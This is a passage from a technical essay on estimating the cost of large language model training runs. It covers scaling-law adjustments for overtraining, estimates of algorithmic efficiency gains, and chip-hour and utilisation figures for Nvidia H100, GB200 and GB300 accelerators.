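Gopher's low χ was a mistake in the sense that its developers would have chosen differently with better information. Overtraining the 70-billion-parameter model, which means training it beyond the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, may have been a good decision. Overtraining takes more operations up front but leaves the developer with a smaller model, which needs less compute in use because each token it reads or writes takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget.

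In the example, the developer uses 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP more than the smallest training run that would produce an equally good model. The developer's model has 70 billion parameters instead of 212 billion, so it uses about 2.8 × 10^11 fewer FLOP per token. This reduction offsets the extra training compute after about 19 trillion tokens of use.

In money, the break-even point comes much sooner, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) assumes 50 per cent utilisation for training and for reading prompts but only 1 per cent for generating text, and an average request of 70 tokens in and 215 out. On those assumptions, and with the same price per chip-hour throughout, the developer would break even after roughly half a trillion tokens. A service handling 10 billion tokens a day would reach that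 total in about 50 days, compared with five years if only operations are counted. The 1 per cent figure is pessimistic for a busy, well-run service, so the actual time is probably somewhere between 50 days and five years.

Sardana and colleagues build this trade-off into the scaling law. They fix the loss and find the model that needs the least total compute for training and use. For a developer who wants the quality of an optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10^13 tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which cuts total compute by 28 per cent. They use DeepMind's original constants, which overstate the gains from long training runs, so the savings are likely to be somewhat smaller.

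Meta deliberately overtrained Llama 3 8B, using 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The simplified formula gives a χ of about 0.2.

Developers now often have a model attempt a question many times and keep the best answer. This multiplies the compute needed to use the model, which strengthens the case for training smaller models for longer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) accounts for this sampling and finds that the best model at every level of compute is considerably smaller and trained for longer. The paper extrapolates this result to 10^25 FLOP, but it reports comparisons between trained models only at 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP.

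A deadline can also be a reason to overtrain a model. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that overtraining can be the cheapest way to reach a given loss in the time available, but undertraining never is.

A low χ is therefore useful for comparing the quality of two models and tells little about whether a developer spent its money well.

### How far the constants can be trusted

The runs behind both fits used far less compute than 10^25 FLOP. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which refits several published sets of results, reports that the reconstructed DeepMind data go up to 16 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens. The example model has four times as many parameters and is trained on 75 times as many tokens. Chinchilla, the best test of the extrapolation, used about a seventeenth of 10^25 FLOP.

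The calculation probably overstates χ for overtrained models. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, with between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling even at the highest ratios, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary runs predicts. If that holds at larger scale, the 70-billion-parameter model gained less from its 24 trillion tokens than calculated, and its χ is below 0.47. The constants that Sardana and colleagues fitted to all their runs give a χ near 0.2, though they report the exponents to only two decimals and say that the formula fits their smallest models badly.

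The constants also depend on the training text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fits the same formula to runs on FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, and on FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered version. The exponents are α = 0.30 and β = 0.43 for FineWeb, and α = 0.36 and β = 0.46 for FineWeb-Edu. With these constants, the example gives χ = 0.08 for FineWeb and χ = 0.10 for FineWeb-Edu.

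Such low values are hard to believe. They imply that the best run of this quality would use only one or two tokens per parameter, about the same ratio as Gopher, which performed clearly worse than Chinchilla. More likely, a β estimated from 50 or 60 runs does not extrapolate to trillions of tokens. The direction may still be right, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by DeepSeek that higher-quality data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

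Work since 2024 mostly supports the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter but gives less support to the formula. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that DeepMind's parameter counts differed by up to 15.2 per cent from those implied by its descriptions of the models. They refitted the law with three versions of the counts, and the optimum stayed near 20 for all three. Shifting every model's count up or down by a fixed amount affected the fit more, with α ranging from 0.20 to 0.48 across the amounts they tried. Such a shift could happen in practice if one team counts the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, and another leaves it out.

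*Power Lines* finds an optimum of about 20.6 tokens per parameter from its own much smaller runs. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) comes close to DeepMind's optimum after tuning the training settings separately for each model size.

Other papers question the method. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that fitting choices, which often go unreported, can change the conclusions considerably. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) deals with the same problem, which is that quite different laws can fit the same runs about equally well.

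*Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised law and tests it against the standard one on several sets of runs. In one full set, the revised law's error was about a third as large when predicting bigger models (0.47 against 1.48) and less than half as large when predicting longer training (0.88 against 1.98). The two errors were nearly equal in the test furthest from the fitted data (2.32 against 2.46), but when the fit used only a restricted part of those runs, the revised law's error in that test was much smaller (1.57 against 9.82). No replacement has yet been tested near 10^25 FLOP, so the replication's constants remain a reasonable default, provided the analyst reports a range.

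### What the formula leaves out

People usually care more about what a model can do than about its loss, but for ordinary pre-trained models the two are closely related. Sardana and colleagues found a tight relationship between their models' loss and their average score on a broad set of tests, and a given reduction in loss raised the score more when the loss was already low. This supports using loss to compare models trained on the same data, but not models trained on different datasets, because E changes too. It was 1.84 on FineWeb and 1.69 on FineWeb-Edu.

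The formula also does not account for better data. *Scaling with Collapse* describes two 900-million-parameter models with the same configuration, one trained on a general dataset and the other on a mix with more educational text, mathematics and code. The first averaged 52.0 per cent on a set of standard tests and the second 54.2 per cent. Both would have the same χ, because it depends only on N and D.

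The formula also treats every token as new. A developer without 24 trillion tokens of good text would have to repeat some, and a model learns less from repeated text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* adds a separate penalty for this.

The adjustment fits mixtures of experts badly, because it is unclear what N should be. Counting only the active parameters of Reflection's Beam gives a χ of 0.26 and adjusted compute of under 10^24 FLOP. But the other experts also store knowledge from training, and developers choose this design because it saves compute, so the adjusted figure is almost certainly too low. Counting all 501 billion parameters gives a plausible ratio of tokens to parameters, 47, but greatly overstates the number of operations. A proper estimate needs a scaling law fitted to mixtures of experts.

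The formula applies even less well to reinforcement learning, whose operations do not go into predicting ordinary text. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's mathematics or programming without lowering its loss on web pages. An analyst can apply χ to the pre-training compute and report the reinforcement learning compute separately, because multiplying the total by χ would discount operations to which the scaling law does not apply.

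## Adjusting the count for better algorithms

The factor χ compares a run with the best run that the same methods allow, so it misses progress over time. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and another in 2026 could both have a χ of 1, yet the newer one would probably produce a better model. To account for this, analysts calculate effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

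The algorithmic gain is the factor by which newer methods have reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance. If developers in 2026 can reach a certain test score with a tenth of the compute it took in 2023, the gain is 10. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 then has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP in 2023 terms. "Algorithmic" here loosely covers changes to the architecture and the training recipe and, in most estimates, better training data.

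Quality-adjusted FLOP accounts for how well a developer used the methods of the time, while effective compute accounts for how good those methods had become. Neither correction changes the cost of the chips. The two overlap because the move from Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's raised χ and also counts as algorithmic progress. An analyst who applies both corrections to a set of older and newer models will count that improvement twice.

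### Where the idea comes from

The measurement goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months.

Forecasters soon used the idea to predict when AI would reach a given level. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "bio anchors" report estimated how much compute a transformative AI system would need with 2020 algorithms, then lowered the requirement over time as algorithms improved. Her median date was around 2050. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, this may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated the rate of improvement. Tom Davidson's 2023 work on AI takeoff speed included effective compute in an economic model. Cotra and Davidson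 both lowered their estimates of algorithmic progress, partly because developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks (standard tests) without improving them as much elsewhere.

Some forecasters now combine the sources of growth in effective compute into one rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from larger investment and 3 from algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold a year. The effective compute of a run fixed at 10^25 FLOP grows only by the factor of 3 from algorithms.

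### Measuring the gain

The simplest method is to fix a benchmark score and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. If that amount falls from C1 to C2 over t years, the annual gain is a factor of (C1 ÷ C2)^(1/t).

Only a few models have similar scores and known training compute, so comparisons between them are noisy. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Annualised, that is a 244-million-fold gain (5^12). Other researchers fit a statistical model that relates compute, performance and release date for all AI models at once. This uses more of the data, but the result depends on the form of the statistical model.

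The adjustment also depends on the score chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because older methods could reach it with a bit more compute. With a hard target, older methods might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, so algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress. Hernandez and Brown had earlier noted that, for a capability models have only just acquired, a comparison with old methods can yield an astronomical number without much meaning.

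### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The most widely used estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It measures performance by loss on Wikipedia articles and Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Its statistical model is the scaling law from the previous section, with the effective numbers of parameters and tokens growing exponentially over time. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, and people usually round it to 3.

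That range is probably too narrow. Epoch AI reports that a recalculation with updated data widened it to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The fit also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Epoch AI cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that dropping this assumption could make growth as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around the short life of most tests. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then related a model's capability to its training compute F:

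capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the methods, which rises as algorithms improve. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed families of models of different sizes trained in the same way. They found only three with enough data, all from Meta, and the average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual gain is a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

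Nearly all the uncertainty comes from k. Estimating k from the original Llama family gives a gain of 5 times a year, while Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including confidence intervals, the estimates range from 1 to 50. With the average k, a developer would need about 500 times more compute to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 without better methods. With the Llama 3.1 k of 0.12, it would need over 6,000 times more. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. When they tracked the models with the best methods (the highest b) instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9 times a year.

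An even higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten common benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median gain is 16-fold a year, and a mean that gives the score levels subjective weights is 57-fold a year.

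MIRI's estimate is for catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. This can be faster than progress at the frontier, because a later developer can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the model it learned from and took about 3 per cent of the compute to train. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so distillation adds little to what the largest runs can achieve.

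Some of the lines behind MIRI's estimate rest on only two models, and the gains for single scores range from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. On the forum LessWrong, where the full version of the estimate appeared as *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a critic argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Leaving them out lowered the mean to 44 times a year and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the point. When asked for a forecast, the critic expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold in a year. That is much more than a threefold gain, though the critic expected it partly because later models are more likely to be tuned to the tests.

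| Estimate | Models released | Performance measure | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Loss on two collections of text | About 3× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Up to late 2025 | Combined scale from 38 benchmarks | About 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Index of ten benchmarks | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted mean) | 2–200× around an overall guess of 20× |

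*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* presents it as reassuring that three sources put the halving time between 6 and 8 months. These are the 2012–2023 estimate, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year, and a figure based on the falling prices of open models. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the price figure measures the cost of using models, while the other two are about training them.

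*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines that price estimate with three training estimates and gets a gain of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes gains after pre-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Epoch says this guess might change from day to day.

### Adding up the individual inventions

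If algorithms really improved this much, researchers should be able to find the improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looks for them, starting from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better algorithms had been worth about 22,000 times more compute by 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, changing one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters) or the way the model tracks word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Together, they made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network language models used before today's standard architecture, the transformer, appeared in 2017. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly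 overlap. Including generous allowances from other studies for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens) brings the total to 76 times. That leaves a gap of about 290 times.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. To reach a loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a lower loss of 2.5, which takes larger runs, it needed 29 times as much, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. When they removed the improvements made to transformers since 2017, the modern version's advantage over the stripped-down one stayed about the same at every size.

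Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical compute level for notable models in 2023, gives the following breakdown:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer (with Kaplan's proportions) | 352 |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's proportions | 3.7 |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88 per cent of the total in logarithmic terms. Gundlach and colleagues put the unexplained part of the 22,000-fold gain at a factor of 6.5, which better data or many small inventions might account for. The unexplained part may be larger, because *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives 22,000 for 2014 to 2023, while Gundlach and colleagues treat it as the total for 2012 to 2023. At the 2.83-fold yearly gain they quote, eleven years would yield a gain of about 93,000 times, which is 28 times what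 they can explain.

The estimate for 2023 also extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which used less than 10^17 FLOP, and 10^25 FLOP is almost three orders of magnitude further. Gundlach and colleagues note that few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might shrink the gap. I trust the finding that the gain grows with scale more than the exact figure of 352.

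### What scale does to a single multiplier

If the efficiency gain from a better algorithm depends on scale, it is a function f(C) of the training compute C. How much more efficient a transformer is than an LSTM would then depend on the size of the run.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. If developers kept making their runs larger for several years but invented nothing new, their models would still seem to become more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that ever larger mixtures of experts would gain 63 per cent a year against LSTMs. Against dense transformers, the same models would stay about twice as efficient, so the measured growth rate would be zero.

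*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states that training compute and algorithmic progress can be multiplied together only if the progress is "scale-free", meaning it helps equally at every scale. The paper calls for estimates at several scales to check this. Ho and colleagues make the same assumption in their estimate of 6x a year because they had too little data to test it. They note that compute requirements might be falling faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21.

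Developers with small budgets gain less from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain expected from hardware.

### Gains that hold only for some capabilities

A gain on one test may not carry over to another. If better mathematical data cuts the compute needed for a given mathematics score tenfold one year, and better code data does the same for a programming score the next, no single capability needs a hundred times less compute, so the two gains should not be multiplied. Ho and colleagues found some specialisation of this kind. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a programming test and worse on one that uses images.

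Much of the gain may come from data, which is especially likely to help some tests more than others. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever gains compute does not explain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training models with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and better recipes to using 3.7 times as much. Together they improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, less than the 44 times implied by multiplying the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues' combined gain was also nearly three times smaller than the product of its parts.

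Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can absorb more lower-quality text. They also think many improvements to the recipes only help in larger runs, so their 1.57 is probably too low for frontier runs. Their score combines ten fairly easy tests, and they expect programming or problem-solving tests to give very different numbers.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for a given capability also varies between developers, by up to 61 times, while improvements shared by all developers account for a factor of only 7.5. A multiplier that depends only on the year leaves out the larger factor, the difference between developers.

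Epoch AI makes the best case for keeping a multiplier. It accepts most of these criticisms and grants that the main estimation methods share similar weaknesses, but it doubts that the methods all show gains of several-fold a year by coincidence. Direct comparisons of models support this. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores far higher than GPT-3 on the general-knowledge test MMLU with about the same training compute. From such comparisons of GPT models, Epoch AI estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year on that test. Capabilities also rose in the year before Epoch AI's article without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that rise, but scale-dependent inventions can't easily do so.

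This seems right for runs of similar size that are a few years apart. Someone pricing a 10^25 FLOP run needs to know the gain at that scale, not the much smaller gain at 10^17 FLOP. But the reply doesn't justify applying a rate from small experiments to large runs, or compounding it over a decade.

### What 10^25 FLOP in 2026 equals in 2023 terms

Three years at 3 times a year is a gain of 27, and at 6 times a year it is 216. The same run of 10^25 FLOP therefore has these values:

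| Gain per year | Source | Gain over three years | Effective compute in 2023 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Patel and Han | 3.9× | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 27× | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 216× | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 1,000× | 1.0 × 10^28 |

The second rate is twice the first, so the ratio between the two answers doubles every year and reaches eight after three years. At 3 times a year, the 2026 run is equivalent to a 2023 run 13 times as large as GPT-4's, using Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. At 6 times a year, it is equivalent to one about 100 times as large. Nobody trained a model of either size in 2023, so neither figure can be checked directly.

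Part of the difference comes from what the two studies measured. The rate of 3 is based on how well models predict text and covers only pre-training, up to 2023. Applying it to 2026 assumes that the trend continued. The rate of 6 is based on benchmark scores and includes reasoning models, which get part of their ability from reinforcement learning. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so some of the measured gain may come from operations missing from the count. An analyst whose 10^25 FLOP includes reinforcement learning should apply the rate of 3 only to the pre-training part.

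Capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so the effect on capability is smaller than the factor of eight suggests. With Ho and colleagues' average k, eight times more compute adds about 0.35 units to their scale, a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The same gains reduce the compute needed to match an older model. In 2026, matching the quality of a 2023 run of 10^25 FLOP would take 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP if the gains are 3 times a year and 4.6 × 10^22 if they are 6 times. On A100s at 50 per cent utilisation, that is about 660,000 or 82,000 chip-hours, compared with 17.8 million for the original. Catch-up estimates suit this calculation best, but MIRI's higher figure of 57 times a year gives an implausibly low result over three years. It implies 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP, only about five times the largest runs in Patel and Han's small-scale experiment. Several of the lines behind that figure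 cover less than a year, and the rate may not last for three.

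## Working out how many chip-hours each accelerator needs

In the cost identity, chip-hours equal the raw count of 10^25 FLOP divided by the product of an accelerator's peak speed, its utilisation and 3,600. Manufacturers publish peak speeds, though often in a form that easily leads to mistakes. Utilisation has to be measured.

### Reading a data sheet

Nvidia's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in BF16 and 3,958 trillion in FP8. Both figures assume sparsity and halve without it, according to a footnote in Nvidia's data sheet for the chip. Sparsity means that half the parameters in each small group are zero, so the chip can skip multiplying by them. Developers usually create those zeros by pruning a model they have already trained. In ordinary training nearly all the parameters are in use, so the usable peaks are 989 trillion in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8.

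The number 1,979 is both the BF16 speed with sparsity and the FP8 speed without it. Using it as the BF16 speed without sparsity will halve the estimated chip-hours and cost.

Readers can also take the wrong speed from a data sheet. In its description of the H100's design, Nvidia (2022) gave two BF16 speeds: 120 trillion operations per second for the general-purpose cores and a preliminary 1,000 trillion for the Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply tables of numbers. Training mostly uses the Tensor Cores, so the higher speed is the relevant one. The H100 also comes in more than one version. The H100 NVL, which plugs into a standard server slot, is about 16 per cent slower than the SXM version that large clusters use.

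Newer chips are often advertised with speeds at even lower precision. *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Specs* (2025, since updated), a guide from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, lists 50,000 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's latest chip, Rubin. That speed is for running finished models at 4-bit precision. Dividing it by the H100's BF16 speed would count one Rubin as 51 H100s, which is far too many for training.

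The data sheet also lists the H100's memory as 80 gigabytes, with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. To stay at its BF16 peak, the chip has to perform about 295 operations for every byte it fetches. Multiplying large matrices comes close to this peak because the chip reuses each number many times. Other steps in training do much less arithmetic per byte, so memory bandwidth limits their speed. The H200 has the same peak speeds as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, which helps when memory is the bottleneck.

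### Why chips run below their peak speed

Large models do not fit on one chip. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that a model with 1.8 trillion parameters needs 10.8 terabytes to store its parameters and the running statistics that training keeps for them. That would fill the memory of 135 H100s, and processing text would take more.

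Developers split the work in three ways, usually all at once:

- Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic of each layer among several chips. They exchange results several times per layer, so developers normally keep this inside one node, where the links are fastest.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips some of the layers, and each group passes its output to the next.
- Data parallelism gives each group a full copy of the model and different text. The groups only need to combine their updates once per step, so this can run over slower links.

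Chips lose time when they wait for these exchanges, when one slow chip holds up the others, when power limits reduce their speed, and when they repeat calculations because they lacked the memory to store the results. The repeated work does not count towards utilisation.

Restarts waste time as well. If a chip or network link fails, the run usually restarts from the last saved copy of the model. Patel and Nishball assume that each network link fails once every five years on average, and that developers save a copy every 100 steps of two seconds each. On 8,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP that needs 7 million chip-hours would last about 37 days and have about 160 link failures. Each failure would waste at most 440 chip-hours of training, and together they would waste at most 1 per cent of the run. If every restart also took ten minutes, the cluster would lose another 3 per cent. Most leading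 developers avoid much of this loss by copying the model's state from the memory of other chips, which loses only one step.

In June 2024, Patel and Nishball estimated that H100s training models with about a trillion parameters reach at best 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit precision and 35 per cent in FP8. They also estimated that training GPT-4 took 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP on about 20,000 A100s over 90 to 100 days, which implies a similar utilisation for the A100, at 40 to 44 per cent of peak.

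### The SemiAnalysis benchmark

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, SemiAnalysis, August 2025) gives more detailed results, from runs on up to about 2,300 H100s. The runs used Nvidia's own benchmarking scripts and training software on Nvidia's internal cluster, so they show what an expert team can get from well-tuned hardware. Many developers train with PyTorch, a more general software library that lacked some of the same optimisations.

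For GPT-3, the test used 128 H100s in four groups of 32, and each group held a full copy of the model. Within a group, four chips shared the arithmetic of each layer. Splitting a layer across eight chips in a node was possible, but each chip would have multiplied smaller matrices and done less arithmetic for every number it exchanged. Patel and Nishball ran the same test with successive versions of Nvidia's software from 2024. The tests on Meta's Llama 3 models varied the number of chips.

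| Model | H100s | Utilisation in BF16 | Utilisation in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, January 2024 software | 128 | 34% | 29.5% |
| GPT-3 175B, December 2024 software | 128 | 54% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,048 | 53.7% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3 405B | 576 to 2,304 | 54% | 43% |

Better software alone raised BF16 utilisation on GPT-3 from 34 per cent in January to 54 per cent in December. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 8.3 million H100-hours at the January rate and 5.2 million at the December rate. The gains seem to have slowed since. On the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, Patel and Nishball found only a slight improvement between November 2024 and April 2025.

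Utilisation of 54 per cent is a best case that a real run is unlikely to match. Patel and Nishball calculate that training Llama 3 405B on 15 trillion tokens in BF16 would cost $29.1 million, which is 20.5 million chip-hours at the $1.42 per chip-hour they assume. Meta used about 50 per cent more chip-hours for the whole run. Its lower utilisation, its interruptions and its 4 per cent more tokens account for the gap almost exactly. By the detailed operation count, Meta's run needed about 7.6 million chip-hours for every 10^25 FLOP, so 40 per cent is a slightly optimistic assumption for planning.

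The same chip can also perform differently at different cloud providers. SemiAnalysis had earlier found that one of Google Cloud's H100 services reached 10 per cent lower utilisation than average on models the size of Llama 70B, and 15 to 20 per cent lower on a mixture-of-experts model.

In the same benchmark, training Llama 3 405B in BF16 took 8.8 joules per token, including the energy used by the whole cluster and its data center. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 9 gigawatt-hours, roughly the annual electricity use of 850 US households.

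### The GB200 and mixtures of experts

Patel and Nishball compared the H100 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 newer GPUs in one rack with very fast links, compared with eight in an H100 node. They estimated that the total cost of ownership per GPU is about 1.6 times as high for the GB200 as for the H100, so the GB200 has to be at least 1.6 times as fast per GPU to be the better buy.

Nvidia's own measurements are well above that. Nvidia's *Performance* page lists 2,063 trillion useful operations per second for a GB200 on Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 and 784 trillion for an H100, which makes the GB200 2.6 times as fast. Constellation Research's *Nvidia releases MLPerf Training results as it ramps AI factories* reports that Nvidia also claimed a factor of 2.6 in the industry benchmark MLPerf. These results are more believable than the fourfold speedup on Nvidia's product page for the GB200.

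Reliability problems reduce the GB200's speed advantage. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball knew of no large training run on GB200 racks, because the copper connections between the chips kept failing and the tools for finding faults were poor. HostZealot's *Nvidia GB200 NVL72 Is Not Yet Ready For Training Advanced AI Models* (2025), a hosting company's summary of their findings, describes a recommendation to train on 64 of the 72 GPUs and keep eight in reserve. A developer who does this gets 2.3 times the speed of an H100 for each of the 72 GPUs it pays for, which is still above 1.6. The warning is also dated, since Reflection's reinforcement learning run for Beam used GB300s, the next version of the chip.

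Utilisation is lower for mixtures of experts. In Nvidia's tests, a GB200 reached 41 per cent of its FP8 peak on Llama 3.1 405B but only 21 per cent on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters. The H100 fell from 40 to 17 per cent. Nvidia explains that the experts sit on different GPUs, so every mixture-of-experts layer has to send each token to its experts and collect the results, in both the forward and the backward pass. The model also does less arithmetic per token, so less of this communication can overlap with computation.

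At Nvidia's measured speeds, 10^25 FLOP in FP8 would take 3.5 million H100-hours for a dense model like Llama and 8.2 million for a mixture of experts like DeepSeek-V3. The DeepSeek-V3 speed was measured with older software, so the true gap is probably smaller. The mixture of experts may still be the better choice, since it usually gives a better model for the same number of operations.

Software keeps changing these numbers. On DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia reports a record of 1,648 trillion operations per second for the GB300, which would take 1.7 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 FLOP. That is about 1.6 times Nvidia's newer figure for the GB200, 1,046 trillion. Nvidia presents the GB300 as about three times as fast, but that comparison uses an early GB200 result of 606 trillion.

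### What FP8 gains and what it risks

FP8 doubles a chip's peak speed, but the speed of an actual run rises by less:

| Model and chip | Useful speed in BF16 (trillion FLOP/s) | Useful speed in FP8 (trillion FLOP/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, H100 | 534 | 851 | 1.59× |
| GPT-3 175B, H100 | 534 | 782 | 1.46× |
| Llama 3 70B, H100 | 531 | 703 | 1.32× |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | 782 | 1,003 | 1.28× |
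| DeepSeek-V3, GB300 | 961 | 1,088 | 1.13× |

The H100 rows come from the SemiAnalysis benchmark (for GPT-3, with the December 2024 software) and the others come from Nvidia. FP8 speeds up matrix multiplication but not the communication between nodes or the steps that stay in 16 bits. If matrix multiplication takes three-quarters of the time in BF16 and FP8 doubles its speed, the whole run becomes 1.6 times as fast. DeepSeek-V3 gains least, probably because communication takes up so much of its training time.

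FP8 risks making the model worse. BF16 can represent numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of 1/128. Nvidia describes two FP8 formats, one with steps of 1/8 between 1 and 2, and another with steps of 1/4 that covers a wider range of values. Values too large for the format get cut off, and very small ones round to zero. If too many of the small corrections in the backward pass round to zero, the model learns less from each token, and training can become unstable.

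The usual remedy is to divide the numbers into blocks and store a scaling factor for each, so that the block fits the range FP8 can represent. According to Nvidia, DeepSeek-V3's original training used blocks of 128 × 128 for parameters and 1 × 128 for the signals between layers. That model is good evidence that FP8 works in large training runs when the scaling is done carefully. Smaller blocks are more accurate but slower. On Llama 3.1 405B, a version of FP8 with blocks of 32 numbers ran 5 per cent slower on the GB200 and 7 per cent slower on the GB300.

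At SemiAnalysis's utilisation figures of 40 per cent for BF16 and 35 per cent for FP8, FP8 is 1.75 times as fast. A developer would therefore save chip-hours with FP8 unless it needed over 75 per cent more operations to produce an equally good model. A small loss of quality would not cancel the saving, but a run that became unstable halfway through and had to start again could.

Some developers may soon use even fewer bits. Nvidia lists a 4-bit format as about a third faster than FP8 on Llama 3.1 405B, on both the GB200 and the GB300. Those tests measure speed, not the quality of a model trained that way.

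### Chip-hours for 10^25 FLOP

The table below assumes 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit precision and 35 per cent in FP8 for every chip. These are the SemiAnalysis values for very large models on H100s. Peak speeds exclude sparsity.

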